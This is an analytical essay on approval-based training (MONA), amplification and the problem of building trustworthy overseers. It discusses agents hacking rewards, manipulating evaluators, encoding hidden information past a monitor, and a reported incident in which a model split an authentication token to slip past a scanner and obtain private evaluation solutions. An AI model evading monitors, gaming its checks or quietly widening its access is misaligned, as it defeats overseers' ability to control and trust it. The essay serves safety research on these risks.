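Developers who want overseers to withhold credit from steps they can't explain still have to find or build such overseers. Critics say this is the alignment problem again, because an agent that learns from approval is only as well aligned as the judgement behind the approval. The overseer must be able to tell useful steps from harmful ones, want what the designers want, and be hard for the agent to manipulate. Designers had hoped to give the agent much the same qualities. If they don't know how to do that, it is unclear why they would know how to build the overseer.

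Under Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper, the agent also has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, so the judge must evaluate steps well even when the agent is trying to sway it. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how hard it is to supply such a judge compared with building a safe agent directly, and this differs across the kinds of judge that proponents have suggested.

### One person scoring each step

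The simplest overseer is a single trustworthy person, but good values don't determine how that person should score actions. In his 2014 proposal, Christiano imagined an agent, Arthur, deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, Arthur expects a score of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so he drives across.

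Suppose Hugh instead gave −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that is about to collapse. Crossing would then have an expected score of $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 1000 = -9.01$, and Arthur would not cross. Hugh wants the same thing in both cases and has changed only how he scores. Christiano thought Hugh would rate more sensibly if he understood what Arthur was thinking and why.

Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways for an overseer to decide how much to approve of a step without seeing its outcome. The overseer can imagine finishing the task themselves and score the step by how much it would help. They consider this one of the safest options but also the most restrictive, because the overseer has to be able to carry out the whole plan. Alternatively, the overseer can estimate how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. This allows more strategies, since people can often judge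 a plan they couldn't have devised or executed. However, the overseer has to make assumptions about the agent's later behaviour, which is part of what the designers are unsure about.

### A learned model of the person

No person could score every step an agent considers. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, notes that even a human in ordinary life considers several plans a second. He thinks an AI doing enough work to matter would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. Its plans would also be expressed in terms of its own internal model of the world, which people can't read. Developers would therefore have to train a model of the person's approval and let the agent consult it.

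Byrnes explains the purpose of such a model by retelling a distinction that Demski drew in 2018. Let $J_0(p)$ be the score that the overseer's present standards give to a plan $p$, and let $J_p(p)$ be the score that the overseer would give after the plan has had its effects, including any effects on the overseer. An agent that maximises the approval it will receive and an agent that defers to the overseer's present standards then solve different problems:

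$$p_{\text{received}} = \arg\max_p J_p(p), \qquad p_{\text{present}} = \arg\max_p J_0(p)$$

Suppose an experiment has failed. The overseer would rate an honest report 6, both now and later. The overseer would rate faked results 10 if convinced they were real, but would rate the plan to fake them 0 if shown it today. An agent that maximises the approval it receives fakes the results, because 10 is higher than 6. An agent that uses the overseer's present standards compares 6 with 0 and writes the honest report. It rejects the deception even if it is certain the deception would work, because it doesn't count the deceived overseer's approval.

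The idea extends an older remedy for wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its own reward. An agent that wants its utility function to output a high number has a reason to edit the function. The remedy is to have the agent judge plans by its current function, which usually rates such edits poorly. Demski called this kind of tampering the easy problem of wireheading, and the manipulation of a human evaluator the hard problem.

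MONA solves only part of the hard problem. Its overseer scores each step before it has consequences, so the agent gains nothing by planning to brainwash the overseer afterwards. But training still rewards any step that the overseer scores highly on seeing it. Christiano acknowledged this problem in *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year after his first proposal. He wrote that the incentive to manipulate operates when people look at an action, not when the agent carries it out, but that an action could be so well optimised that merely viewing it distorts their judgement. He added that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

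The scheme has a further gap if people can enter scores late, because the overseer's present standards protect the overseer only if the agent can't later enter the scores itself. In one version of Christiano's 2014 design, the overseer, Hugh, could go back and rate past actions, and the agent, Arthur, learned to predict those ratings. A commenter pointed out that Arthur might learn that an action gets full marks if it leads to Arthur taking over the input and entering full marks. Christiano replied that such a belief could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and suggested making actions too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control.

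The learned model can also judge actions differently from the person it stands in for. Demski illustrated one way this could happen with an AI that learns from labelled examples what it means to build a bridge. Because people label the examples, a rule such as "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building" will always fit them at least as well as the intended rule. Adding more negative examples doesn't help, because the unintended rule fits those labels too. Similarly, a model of Hugh's approval could learn to predict either what Hugh would endorse or what Hugh happened to enter. Where Hugh was tired or mistaken, the second fits the data better.

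Demski suggested letting people evaluate the AI's hypotheses directly, for example by classifying invented cases set in worlds where nobody labels anything. That would require explaining the AI's concepts in terms people understand, which he expected to raise many problems of its own.

Another critic of Christiano's work argued that a person's conscience is large, and that whether a small decision is acceptable often depends on considerations far removed from it. An agent that consulted a full model of the conscience for every small decision would be too slow to compete, but one that used quick approximations would predictably miss some of those considerations.

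Byrnes nevertheless thinks people offer a working example of the arrangement. He imagines Alex, who greatly admires a man, also called Hugh, who values honesty highly. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, and so has a reason to dislike it. Byrnes attributes this to an innate reward in the human brain, and takes it as evidence that judging plans by an admired person's present standards is compatible with powerful general intelligence.

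The example also shows the weakness. As Byrnes notes, Alex acts on what he believes Hugh values, which may not be what Hugh values. One commenter asked what would correct imagined approval once it had drifted from what is actually good. Another wondered whether an AI might come to seek approval from other AIs instead of people. Byrnes told the first commenter that he was studying a mechanism and had no plan for alignment, and in his post he says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

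### Handing the forecast to a market

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer who wants better forecasts could get them from a research team or a prediction market. The agent could then use any plan that these forecasters understand, even if the overseer doesn't. They warn that the overseer then has a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone with different interests to do a job that one can't fully check.

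The loan task's prediction market shows how the interests diverge. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays out the agent's reward. The contract is worth about 0.4 to a trader who misses the hidden nationality and nearly 1 to a trader who notices it. The trader who notices can profit by buying at any price in between, and this buying pushes up the price that the overseer uses as approval.

Nobody in this market has lied or made a mistake. Traders who are better at finding hidden codes will make the price more accurate and the approval worse. The overseer could pay them for reporting unwanted behaviour, but someone who can recognise the code would have to decide which reports are true. The designers can't pay traders according to the summary's true worth because they have no measure of it.

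This kind of delegation gives the overseer more knowledge, but it doesn't ensure that the delegates have good intentions. A team of researchers who share the overseer's aims would be safer than traders who are paid for accuracy, but the overseer has to know that the researchers share those aims. People have some experience checking this in other people, and much less in AI systems.

### Building the overseer from assisted copies

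Christiano's main answer is amplification, which aims to keep the overseer stronger than the agent at every stage. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post, gives a compact definition. The process begins with a human $H$ and a simple agent $A_0$. Amplification puts the human together with many copies of the agent. Distillation then trains a new agent to do what this team does, but faster, and the process repeats:

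$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distil}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

In an approval-based version, a human working with many copies of the new agent's predecessor scores the new agent's steps. A single new agent would have to outwit this whole team, and the predecessor may be nearly as capable as it is. The team is too slow to do the agent's work itself, as Rohin Shah pointed out in his exchange with Ngo, but the agent it trains could still surpass unaided humans.

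Christiano's argument for safety is an induction. A human can judge a very weak agent. If $A_n$ is trustworthy, then a team of the human and copies of $A_n$ should be able to judge $A_{n+1}$, which is only slightly more capable. Because each step in capability is small, nobody has to align an extremely powerful system all at once.

The induction requires that errors don't build up. Suppose each round adds an error $d$ and passes on a multiple $k$ of the error that it inherited:

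$$e_{n+1} = k\,e_n + d$$

If $d$ is 0.01 and each team catches half the inherited error ($k = 0.5$), the error levels off at 0.02. If the inherited error instead grows by a tenth each time it is passed on ($k = 1.1$), the total reaches about 1.64 after 30 rounds and keeps growing. Small steps are therefore safe only if each team repairs its predecessors' faults faster than it makes them worse.

Christiano expected successive agents to correct flaws in alignment. He thought a partly corrigible agent, meaning one that partly helps people correct it, would want its successor to be more corrigible. One critic expected the opposite, because an agent that doesn't fully understand the purpose of correction can't design its successor to serve that purpose. The critic imagined an early assistant that learns to hide distressing information because people rate upsetting reports poorly. Later overseers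 would rely on its descendants for information, so the fault could become permanent, and each overseeing team might be more capable than the last but still unable to notice it.

Christiano invited such objections through his *Prize for probable problems*. The awards included $5,000 for Wei Dai's work on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. A commenter received $3,000 for arguing that security amplification, which means making the assembled overseer harder to attack than its members, is probably more difficult than it seems.

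### Yudkowsky's challenge and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in detail against amplification in 2018. He warned that he might be misunderstanding Christiano's view, and Christiano replied within the text.

Yudkowsky first argued that a system made of trustworthy parts isn't necessarily trustworthy. Christiano had described a large amplified system as people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese answers by following rules. That person's taste in restaurants can't influence the orders the room writes. Similarly, kind and honest workers can't direct a computation toward good ends if they don't understand what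 it is doing.

Christiano replied that his argument didn't assume that trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole. He thought misalignment came from particular optimization pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that did no dangerous optimization, combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing dangerous optimization, and repeat the process.

Yudkowsky then asked how such a system could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses curvature information. In his example, each worker starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end. He couldn't see how a succession of these workers would arrive at the method, unless they were blindly operating a larger program that understood it. Their good intentions would then have no influence on the result. Christiano expected that even people with little time would eventually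 converge on good enough answers. He thought the real disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be divided into small pieces, and hoped to test this on simple tasks.

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closer to agreeing about manipulation. Yudkowsky expected that a system trained to win the approval of overseers much less intelligent than itself would find ways to hack them. Christiano agreed that aligned workers could together carry out unaligned optimization, in which case "we're back to square one". He thought amplification would work only if it avoided this.

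Yudkowsky used a program that solves a Rubik's Cube as an example of work that overseers would find hard to judge. They can run the program and see that it works, but it is much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Exact imitation of a trustworthy human would avoid the problem, since the copy would have only the human's own properties. But Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation would take a system more capable than a person, and that inexact imitation could quickly lose this protection.

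Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was relying instead on informed oversight and on techniques for finding the situations in which an agent would behave worst, or for proving that there are none. In informed oversight, a smarter overseer also sees into the agent's thinking, perhaps because the two share part of a neural network. He considered both hard and said he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

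Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano agreed that the difficulties he raised were legitimate but thought other approaches faced them too. Christiano's concession about informed oversight is important for the relocation objection because it means that even a smarter overseer needs access to what the agent knows.

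Christiano was still working on this in December 2022, when he discussed AI supervision with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. He described a planning AI and a supervising AI as two parts of one model, trained on the same data, with people using the supervisor's answers to evaluate plans. Alfour asked how the supervisor would keep up with what the planner learned. Christiano asked why the planner's abilities would extend to new situations when the supervisor's didn't. But he said his own research concerned cases where the planner implicitly understands something and the supervisor doesn't use that knowledge in its answers. A shared network makes the knowledge available, but developers still have to train the supervisor to report it.

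### Why Byrnes rejects amplification

Byrnes keeps the idea of judging plans by an overseer's present standards but rejects amplification as a way to build the judge. His objection is more about ability than trust. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he argues that training a model to imitate people can't give it their capacity to go on learning. The model's weights stay fixed after training, so it would have to reproduce, by reading and writing text, what a brain does by changing itself over weeks or months.

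He proposes a thought experiment in which a language model learns from data with all linear algebra removed and then receives textbooks on the subject. He predicts that the model couldn't extend the ideas in the textbooks. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, and the model has only a fixed number of layers to work through such a sequence for each word it produces.

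One commenter answered that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them. Byrnes thought such notes would be another textbook that the model has to understand from scratch at every word. The commenter still found it plausible that reinforcement learning could teach models to write notes they can absorb quickly, and doubted that automating AI research would need conceptual advances as deep as linear algebra. Another commenter pointed to new methods for turning documents into weight updates almost instantly. Byrnes said that nobody had done his experiment, so the participants were relying largely on intuition about what current designs could do.

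Each round of amplification trains a new agent, so Byrnes's argument applies to what the team can work out within a round, while the copies' weights are fixed and only the human is learning. Yudkowsky raises a similar question about workers who have a day to learn algebra. If Byrnes is right, the team would eventually meet ideas it can't master and would stop being stronger than an agent that learns by other means. The overseer would then fail because it lacked understanding, even if every copy in it were trustworthy.

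### What an AI monitor missed

Developers already use AI judges, and the monitor in the loan experiment shows how one can fail. Farquhar and colleagues used a fixed copy of the agent's own base model, which had access to everything the agent wrote and was supposed to penalise even implicit discussion of nationality. Its average penalty stayed below 0.002, out of a maximum of 1, for both outcome-trained and MONA agents, so its scores did not help identify which agents were hiding something.

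In one example, a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 applied for a $5,000 loan. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary called her debt-to-income ratio very low. When it described her as English, the summary said that the same figures left very little disposable income and needed careful consideration. Neither summary mentions nationality, so a reader who sees only one has little reason to suspect that nationality affected it. A more capable monitor that still read one summary at a time might have done no better.

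This result comes from one old model on an artificial task, so it is weak evidence of how often current AI judges misjudge the steps of long tasks. It does show that recognising a trick and not rewarding it are separate demands, which the relocation objection tends to combine. The monitor didn't recognise the encoding but gave it no extra approval, so the MONA agents stayed honest. Traders in the prediction market would recognise the encoding and reward it through their prices.

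### Whether the relocated problem is smaller

Christiano's other defence is that rival designs need a judge too. *Abstract approval-direction* compares two agents. One picks the action $a$ with the highest $V(a)$, the extent to which its human operator would consider $a$ good on reflection. The other maximises a utility function $U$. Christiano himself raises the critics' charge that approval hides the hard problems in the definition of $V$ or in the agent's internal workings. Designers still have to specify who the operator is and what counts as reflection, and to build something that reliably maximises $V$. But designers who choose $U$ have to solve corresponding problems, so Christiano doesn't count these problems against approval in particular.

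This is a fair reply to someone who prefers goal-directed agents, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts that either design will work. The problem could also be worse for one design than for the other. Christiano's better argument is that one part of the problem shrinks when people judge actions instead of whole futures. Judging a whole future, perhaps billions of years long, might require people to become far wiser and to settle every open question about what they value. Judging an action requires much less, because the judge needs to know only what the agent knows.

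He illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the agent's evidence makes it 60% likely that the diamond is in box A. An overseer with the same evidence who thinks about it for at least as long will also favour box A. Approving that choice is enough to guide the agent well, so the overseer doesn't have to discover where the diamond is.

Knowing everything the agent knows is still a demanding standard when the agent has read more than any person could. Christiano recognised that in practice people would have perhaps a week with their AI assistants to reach a judgement, and he left open whether this would inform them well enough. But MONA can tolerate some ignorance in the overseer. If the agent knows that box B is better and the overseer can't see why, the agent loses a diamond but has learned nothing dangerous.

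Moving the alignment problem into the overseer makes it easier if the overseer is cautious and has modest ambitions. The overseer has to be sensible and hard to fool about one step at a time, which is less difficult than specifying everything that matters about the results. The problem gets harder again when developers want to use knowledge that the overseer lacks, because they have to bring in a stronger judge and establish what that judge is trying to do.

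In a discussion with Christiano, Alfour worried that an aligned AI might build, or become part of, a larger system that was hard to align. Christiano answered that this only moves the problem elsewhere, and that at some point one has to get to the real difficulty. The same is true of overseers. If one person does the judging, the difficulty is that person's competence and honesty, which other people can examine. If the judge comes from the twentieth round of amplification, its trustworthiness depends on every earlier round having preserved the first overseer's standards, and by then unaided people may be unable to check whether they did.

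## Whether errors in approval do less harm than errors in reward

Any overseer, whether one person or the product of twenty rounds of amplification, will sometimes misjudge a step. The proponents' central defence is that such mistakes do less harm than mistakes in a reward. In his exchange with Ngo, Shah argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan the best one available, while a small error in approval is unlikely to encourage anything catastrophic and will usually produce one mistaken step. His claim covers only what training rewards, not goals that an agent picks up in some other way.

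### How one wrong number spreads

Suppose an agent manages a warehouse and earns 10 points if the stock records show nothing missing. Something is missing about half the time, so honest stocktaking earns 5 points on average. The designers have overlooked that the agent can also earn the 10 points by spending twenty steps gaining access to the right system and then deleting the records. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, 10 points twenty steps away are worth about 8.2 now. Outcome-based training therefore favours deletion and reinforces the twenty steps that lead to it, so one error in the reward changes the agent's behaviour in twenty situations where the reward was correct.

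An overseer might also wrongly approve of deleting the records, perhaps because the agent describes it as tidying up. But this mistake matters only once the agent can delete them, and training wouldn't steer the agent toward that situation unless the overseer also overrated the earlier steps.

Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which an agent trained on the score learned to go around in circles. He thought a person judging each move wouldn't have approved of the circling. He accepted that a person giving the rewards would mostly have prevented it too, so his argument depended on people being better at giving approval than at giving rewards. Ngo agreed that approval is more natural when everyone knows what the agent should do, but thought the advantage disappears for agents that are supposed to find new strategies, because nobody knows the value of their actions in advance.

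The defence also depends on what counts as a small error. If every reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, an agent that maximises the faulty total over $T$ steps falls at most $2\varepsilon T$ below the best true total, because the faulty total can be up to $\varepsilon T$ too high for the agent's plan and up to $\varepsilon T$ too low for the best plan. The same limit applies when every approval score is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal $Q$-value, so approval has no advantage when errors are small everywhere. It may be at a disadvantage, since an approval score has to account for the rest of the task and is therefore harder to get within $\varepsilon$ than the reward for one step.

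Shah's argument works better for errors that are large but confined to a few situations, like the one in the warehouse. Ngo objected to measuring errors this way, because one can describe the same task as having more or fewer situations. He cared about errors in the process that generates the scores, since one such error can distort many scores. For instance, if the overseer believes that deleting old records is always good housekeeping, the steps toward deletion will look good too.

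Christiano gives another reason for optimism in *Act based agents*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Act-based agents serve their users' short-term preferences about what to do next. Christiano argues that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of an agent killing its user. He thinks a very wide range of interpretations of human preferences around the right one are good enough. An agent that starts with any of these will ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and he expects these habits to lead it to the right interpretation eventually.

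A rough model of human preferences is enough here only if someone can tell that a step will get the user killed. Almost everyone would disapprove of poisoning a town, but an overseer with excellent values might approve of opening a valve without knowing what flows through it. Christiano's argument therefore covers errors about what people want better than errors about what an action will do. He also didn't know at what scale outcomes stop being robust to errors. A chess player's preferences, for example, range from the next move to the loss of a bishop, the result of the game and the respect that winning might bring.

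In another discussion of Christiano's work, one commenter expected that a worse model of approval would make an agent less useful but not hostile. Another doubted that using approval was much more robust than rival designs, because the model still has to capture what it would mean for a person to consider an action at length.

Farquhar and colleagues' test of noisy approval in Camera Dropbox gives some support to the view that errors in approval do less harm. The noise tended to make agents with short horizons fail at the task without leading them to block the camera. However, systematic errors and a large choice of actions would be a harder test, since the errors here were random and an agent on a small grid has only a few possible moves.

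### Going back after a wrong step

A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post imagined training a computer-using agent on a trillion small actions, with AI models debating the merits of each. The commenter worried that the agent would learn actions that impress the judges but don't get anything done.

Shah answered with the example of booking a restaurant table. Suppose an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu". The overseer can see what has happened so far, so they should approve of going back next, and then of clicking "Book". Shah saw no reason for the overseer to repeat the mistake immediately. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient and sometimes click the wrong link, but still get the table. He also recommended letting the overseer see the screen that directly follows each action, which would prevent many such errors. Another commenter suggested letting the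 overseer undo an action after seeing its result.

A simple calculation shows how much recovery can help. Suppose an agent that is on course takes a wrong step 5% of the time, and an agent that is off course gets back at the next step 90% of the time. In the long run it will be off course for

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.90} \approx 5\%$$

of its steps, no matter how long the task is.

Agents trained on outcomes can also recover from a wrong click, because they still aim to complete the booking. They differ from approval-trained agents when the error is in the training signal itself. An outcome-trained agent that has found an undeserved reward has a reason to keep collecting it and to resist being stopped. An approval-trained agent gains nothing by defending an earlier step that the overseer wrongly approved, so it loses nothing by going back if the overseer now prefers that.

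For an error in approval to do less harm than an error in reward, the agent must be able to undo the mistaken step. Opening the wrong menu page wastes a second or two, but an agent can't unsend an email or make people forget a password it has published. The overseer must also realise that something went wrong. If the mistaken step switched off the log that the overseer reads, the next judgement will be worse than the last, and the overseer may never approve the repair.

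### How errors add up over a long task

Without recovery, even a careful overseer will fail on a long enough task. If the overseer has a 1% chance of approving a harmful step each time, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one harmful step in 100 is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

To keep the risk over a 100-step task down to 1%, the overseer could afford an error rate of only about 0.01% per step. A higher error rate is tolerable if the agent reverses most harmful steps before they do damage. If 1% of steps are harmful and the agent reverses 99% of those in time, only 0.01% of all steps cause lasting harm, and the risk over 100 steps falls to about 1%. Over 10,000 steps, the risk is about 63%.

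The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, though. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that the overseer has a fixed blind spot and will approve a harmful step every time. The probability of any harm over 100 steps is then 1%, rather than the 63% for independent errors, but when harm occurs, all 100 steps are harmful. The average number of harmful steps per task is one in both cases.

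Shared errors like this also make it harder for the agent to recover from a mistake. Shah's restaurant example assumes that the overseer approved the wrong click through inattention and will be attentive a moment later. An overseer who believes that people book tables on the menu page will approve of the click and then disapprove of going back.

Training widens the difference between careless and consistent mistakes. An agent learns from many scored steps, so one careless score has little effect on its policy, and careless scores in opposite directions tend to cancel out. A consistent mistake pushes the policy in the same direction every time. An overseer's overall error rate may therefore be a poor predictor of how often the trained agent will do harm. A better predictor is how often the overseer misjudges the same kind of step in the same direction.

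Errors can also cause further errors. An overseer who is wrong 1% of the time in familiar situations might be wrong 10% of the time once a bad step has led somewhere unfamiliar. The chance of a first error would still be 63%, but more would go wrong afterwards than if the error rate had stayed at 1%.

### Choosing the step that the overseer overrates

These calculations treat harmful steps as accidents. An agent that looks for the step with the highest score is more likely to find the overseer's mistakes than one that picks steps at random.

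Suppose an agent has 1,000 equally good options, and the overseer's errors in scoring them follow a standard normal distribution. About two thirds of the errors are within one standard deviation of zero. The agent picks the option with the highest score, which is the one with the largest positive error. On average, that option is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations, even though the overseer is unbiased across all the options.

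This needn't be harmful. If the options' true worth varies as much as the errors do, half of the winner's high score comes from error and half from real merit, so the winner is still about 2.3 standard deviations better than the average option. Adding more options doesn't make much difference, since even with a million the largest error averages only about 4.9 standard deviations.

Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one of the 1,000 options is a disaster that the overseer mistakenly scores at 5, while the other 999 are harmless and have the normal errors described above. An agent that chooses the highest score would pick the disaster almost every time, because the highest-scoring harmless option usually scores about 3.2, whereas an agent choosing at random would pick it once in 1,000 tries. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect even if the agent never considers 1,000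 options at once, because the agent tries variations over many episodes and training strengthens those that score well.

One remedy is quantilization, in which an agent aims to do fairly well by the standard of some trusted range of behaviour instead of choosing the option with the very best score. If it picked at random from the top tenth of the options in this example, it would choose the disaster once in 100 tries. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers would struggle to decide how good is good enough and which range of behaviour to start from.

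Selection affects rewards as well as approval, and probably more severely. With ten options at each of 50 steps, outcome-based training can in principle favour any of $10^{50}$ sequences, while one-step training compares ten options at a time. The MONA team also expects a hack confined to one step to be useless more often than dangerous. Approval may therefore still be safer than reward, but selection undermines the idea that an overseer's errors stay small, because the agent tends to act on the largest ones.

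Turner, who had defended approval against Ngo, later became concerned about this problem. He came to class approval-directed agents as one of the designs that search for plans an evaluator will rate highly. He argued that if training rewards an agent for raising an evaluator's output, the agent will get good at finding ways to exploit the evaluator, such as studying how it works. An agent that simply wanted diamonds would rarely think of such plans, because its training never rewarded them. Shah replied that both agents depend on some part of the system noticing when a plan involves a trick. He thought the comparison depended on how bad an evaluator would be at noticing, which neither of them could settle by argument.

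### Good steps that lead somewhere bad

An overseer can also judge every step reasonably and still approve a dangerous sequence. For example, an agent that maintains a company's servers might ask to read the logs to help it find faults. It might then ask to edit configuration files, then to restart services without waiting for confirmation, and finally to adjust the thresholds that trigger alerts, because false alarms keep interrupting its work. Each request saves someone time, but together they let the agent change the system without anyone being told.

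Farquhar and colleagues accept that the path to a hack nobody can reverse might look best to people at every step. They also explain why they can't prove that short horizons prevent this. Their paper describes a decision problem in which an agent chooses between two paths, each three steps long. The following rewards reproduce its totals:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
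| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1, takes the upper path and gets a return of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and gets −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the upper path again. So a longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return.

A short horizon doesn't always prevent hacks. Suppose that in the same example, the 100 on the upper path is an undeserved reward for tampering with a sensor. The one-step agent reaches the hack because the first step happens to look slightly better, and the two-step agent avoids it. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as finding a hack "by accident". Any theorem that one-step training never leads to hacks would have to rule out such cases by assuming something about the tasks an agent will meet.

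They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than hacks that an agent is trained to find. Strategies that look good for a long time but turn out badly are hard to come across in the real world, and they think a short-sighted agent is highly unlikely to find one without planning. This argument is convincing when the steps of a hack look good for unrelated reasons. If a hack needs ten odd steps and each has a 1 in 20 chance of looking best to the overseer, the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 10 trillion. But that calculation assumes the steps are independent, as did the one that gave 63%. The maintenance agent's requests all look good for the same reason, which is that more access makes an agent more useful. Ngo's argument about power-seeking therefore applies most strongly to sequences like this.

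Another commenter on the blog post compared MONA to an economic model in which each generation cares only about itself. In that model, a generation can predict what the next will do, undo its predecessor's policies or limit what its successors can do. The MONA team replied that the overseer's foresight should prevent most such conflicts between steps, but that a bad enough overseer could cause them.

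### A monitor that looked at one action at a time

An evaluator that considers actions separately can miss a great deal, as a case at OpenAI shows. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work on its own for very long periods and gave to some of its staff. During one task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the complete string never appeared in what the scanner checked.

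OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve. It paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session and can stop it to alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

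The scanner was a much weaker judge than the overseer MONA calls for, because it searched for one pattern and didn't take into account what the model was trying to do. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner. A person who read that step along with the earlier ones would have had good reason to reject it. So the incident is strong evidence against judging actions in isolation, but much weaker evidence against judging each action in light of the earlier ones, as Shah's restaurant overseer does.

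OpenAI was also describing how it monitors a model in use, not how it scores steps in training. The incident doesn't show whether an agent trained on approval would have tried the same trick. It does suggest that overseers could ask at every step what the agent's actions so far seem to be working toward. They can answer that from the agent's history without waiting for the results.

OpenAI has since combined the two kinds of check. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, an AI reviewer examines an agent's recent activity at the end of each turn, and a second system reconstructs the sequence of events if something looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company relies heavily on monitoring during training.

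### How large a step should be

These risks all depend on how much an agent can do before the overseer next scores it. Farquhar and colleagues treat a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to, such as a reply in a conversation or the result of a request to a website. If a step is large enough to contain a whole hack, MONA does not discourage the hack. Dividing that step spreads the hack over several smaller ones, and training then gives the agent no credit for setting it up.

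Smaller steps have drawbacks, however. If a task takes 10,000 clicks and an overseer spends one minute on each, judging the task takes about 167 hours. Judging groups of 100 clicks for ten minutes each takes about 17 hours. It is also hard to tell the purpose of a single click, so an overseer may approve it simply because they see no reason to object. And the overseer has to do more of the planning when the task is divided into more steps. Shah told the commenter who proposed a trillion tiny actions that, if each was as small as a single click, it would be better to consider much larger actions of perhaps 100 clicks each.

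Designers can also keep the steps small and train the agent on rewards from a few steps ahead. This version of MONA uses the task's own rewards over a fixed number of steps and the overseer's approval for everything beyond them. Farquhar and colleagues warn that rewards beyond this window can still influence training indirectly, because they shape the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards an earlier step receives within its own window. They find the effect hard to predict but expect it to be milder than that of training directly on the later rewards. The results with noisy approval in Camera Dropbox also suggest that poor approval can do harm indirectly. If the agent performs badly, its developers may lengthen the horizon to compensate, which brings back the incentive to hack.

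The number of clicks is a poor measure of a step's size. An agent can fill in a long form without risk and then delete a database with one click. The blog post recommends choosing steps so that each has only a limited effect, but designers can't divide a single click. For an action like the deletion, they would need a delay, a backup or a second opinion before it takes effect, because the overseer won't get a chance to approve undoing it.

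## Whether an overseer can approve plans it does not understand

An overseer that withholds approval from steps it does not understand will fail to approve some excellent ones. Critics regard this as a limit on what an agent can learn from approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They compare the strategies that experts understand to an area lit by a spotlight. Agents trained on outcomes can leave the lit area, and people can then only guess whether their actions are good. Research on stronger overseers aims to widen the lit area, while MONA keeps the agent inside it. A commenter on their blog post asked whether even a harmless superhuman agent would routinely have to leave the lit area, since its plans would differ so much from anything a person could conceive.

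### How training removes a brilliant step

Common training methods make a step more likely if it scores better than the agent's usual steps in the same situation, and less likely if it scores worse. Suppose an agent is designing a factory and its usual steps score about 5. It then tries a change that would double the factory's output, for a reason the overseer can't see. The change looks odd and expensive to the overseer, who scores it 3. Outcome-based training would eventually have rewarded the extra output, but under MONA the output never affects the step's score, so the agent makes the change less and less often.

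Now suppose the agent makes the same odd change because it will later let the agent falsify the output figures. The overseer sees the same change and again gives it a 3. MONA protects the designers here because the overseer doesn't need to know why the agent made the change. But no rule based on the available evidence could approve the brilliant version without also approving the harmful one.

The standard example of a brilliant step is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised how good it was only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They add that Go is unusual because its reward is perfectly specified. In a task with a faulty reward, a baffling strategy that scores well might be a real discovery, or it might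 score well only because the reward no longer measures what people want. They don't think people can reliably tell the difference.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that AlphaGo's Move 37 was so far beyond human understanding. Lee thought about the move for a long time instead of dismissing it. Commentators called it unusual but seemed to see some sense in it. Filan guessed that a 5-dan amateur, a good player but much weaker than a professional, would have rated it poorly, while a top professional of the time might have rated it highly.

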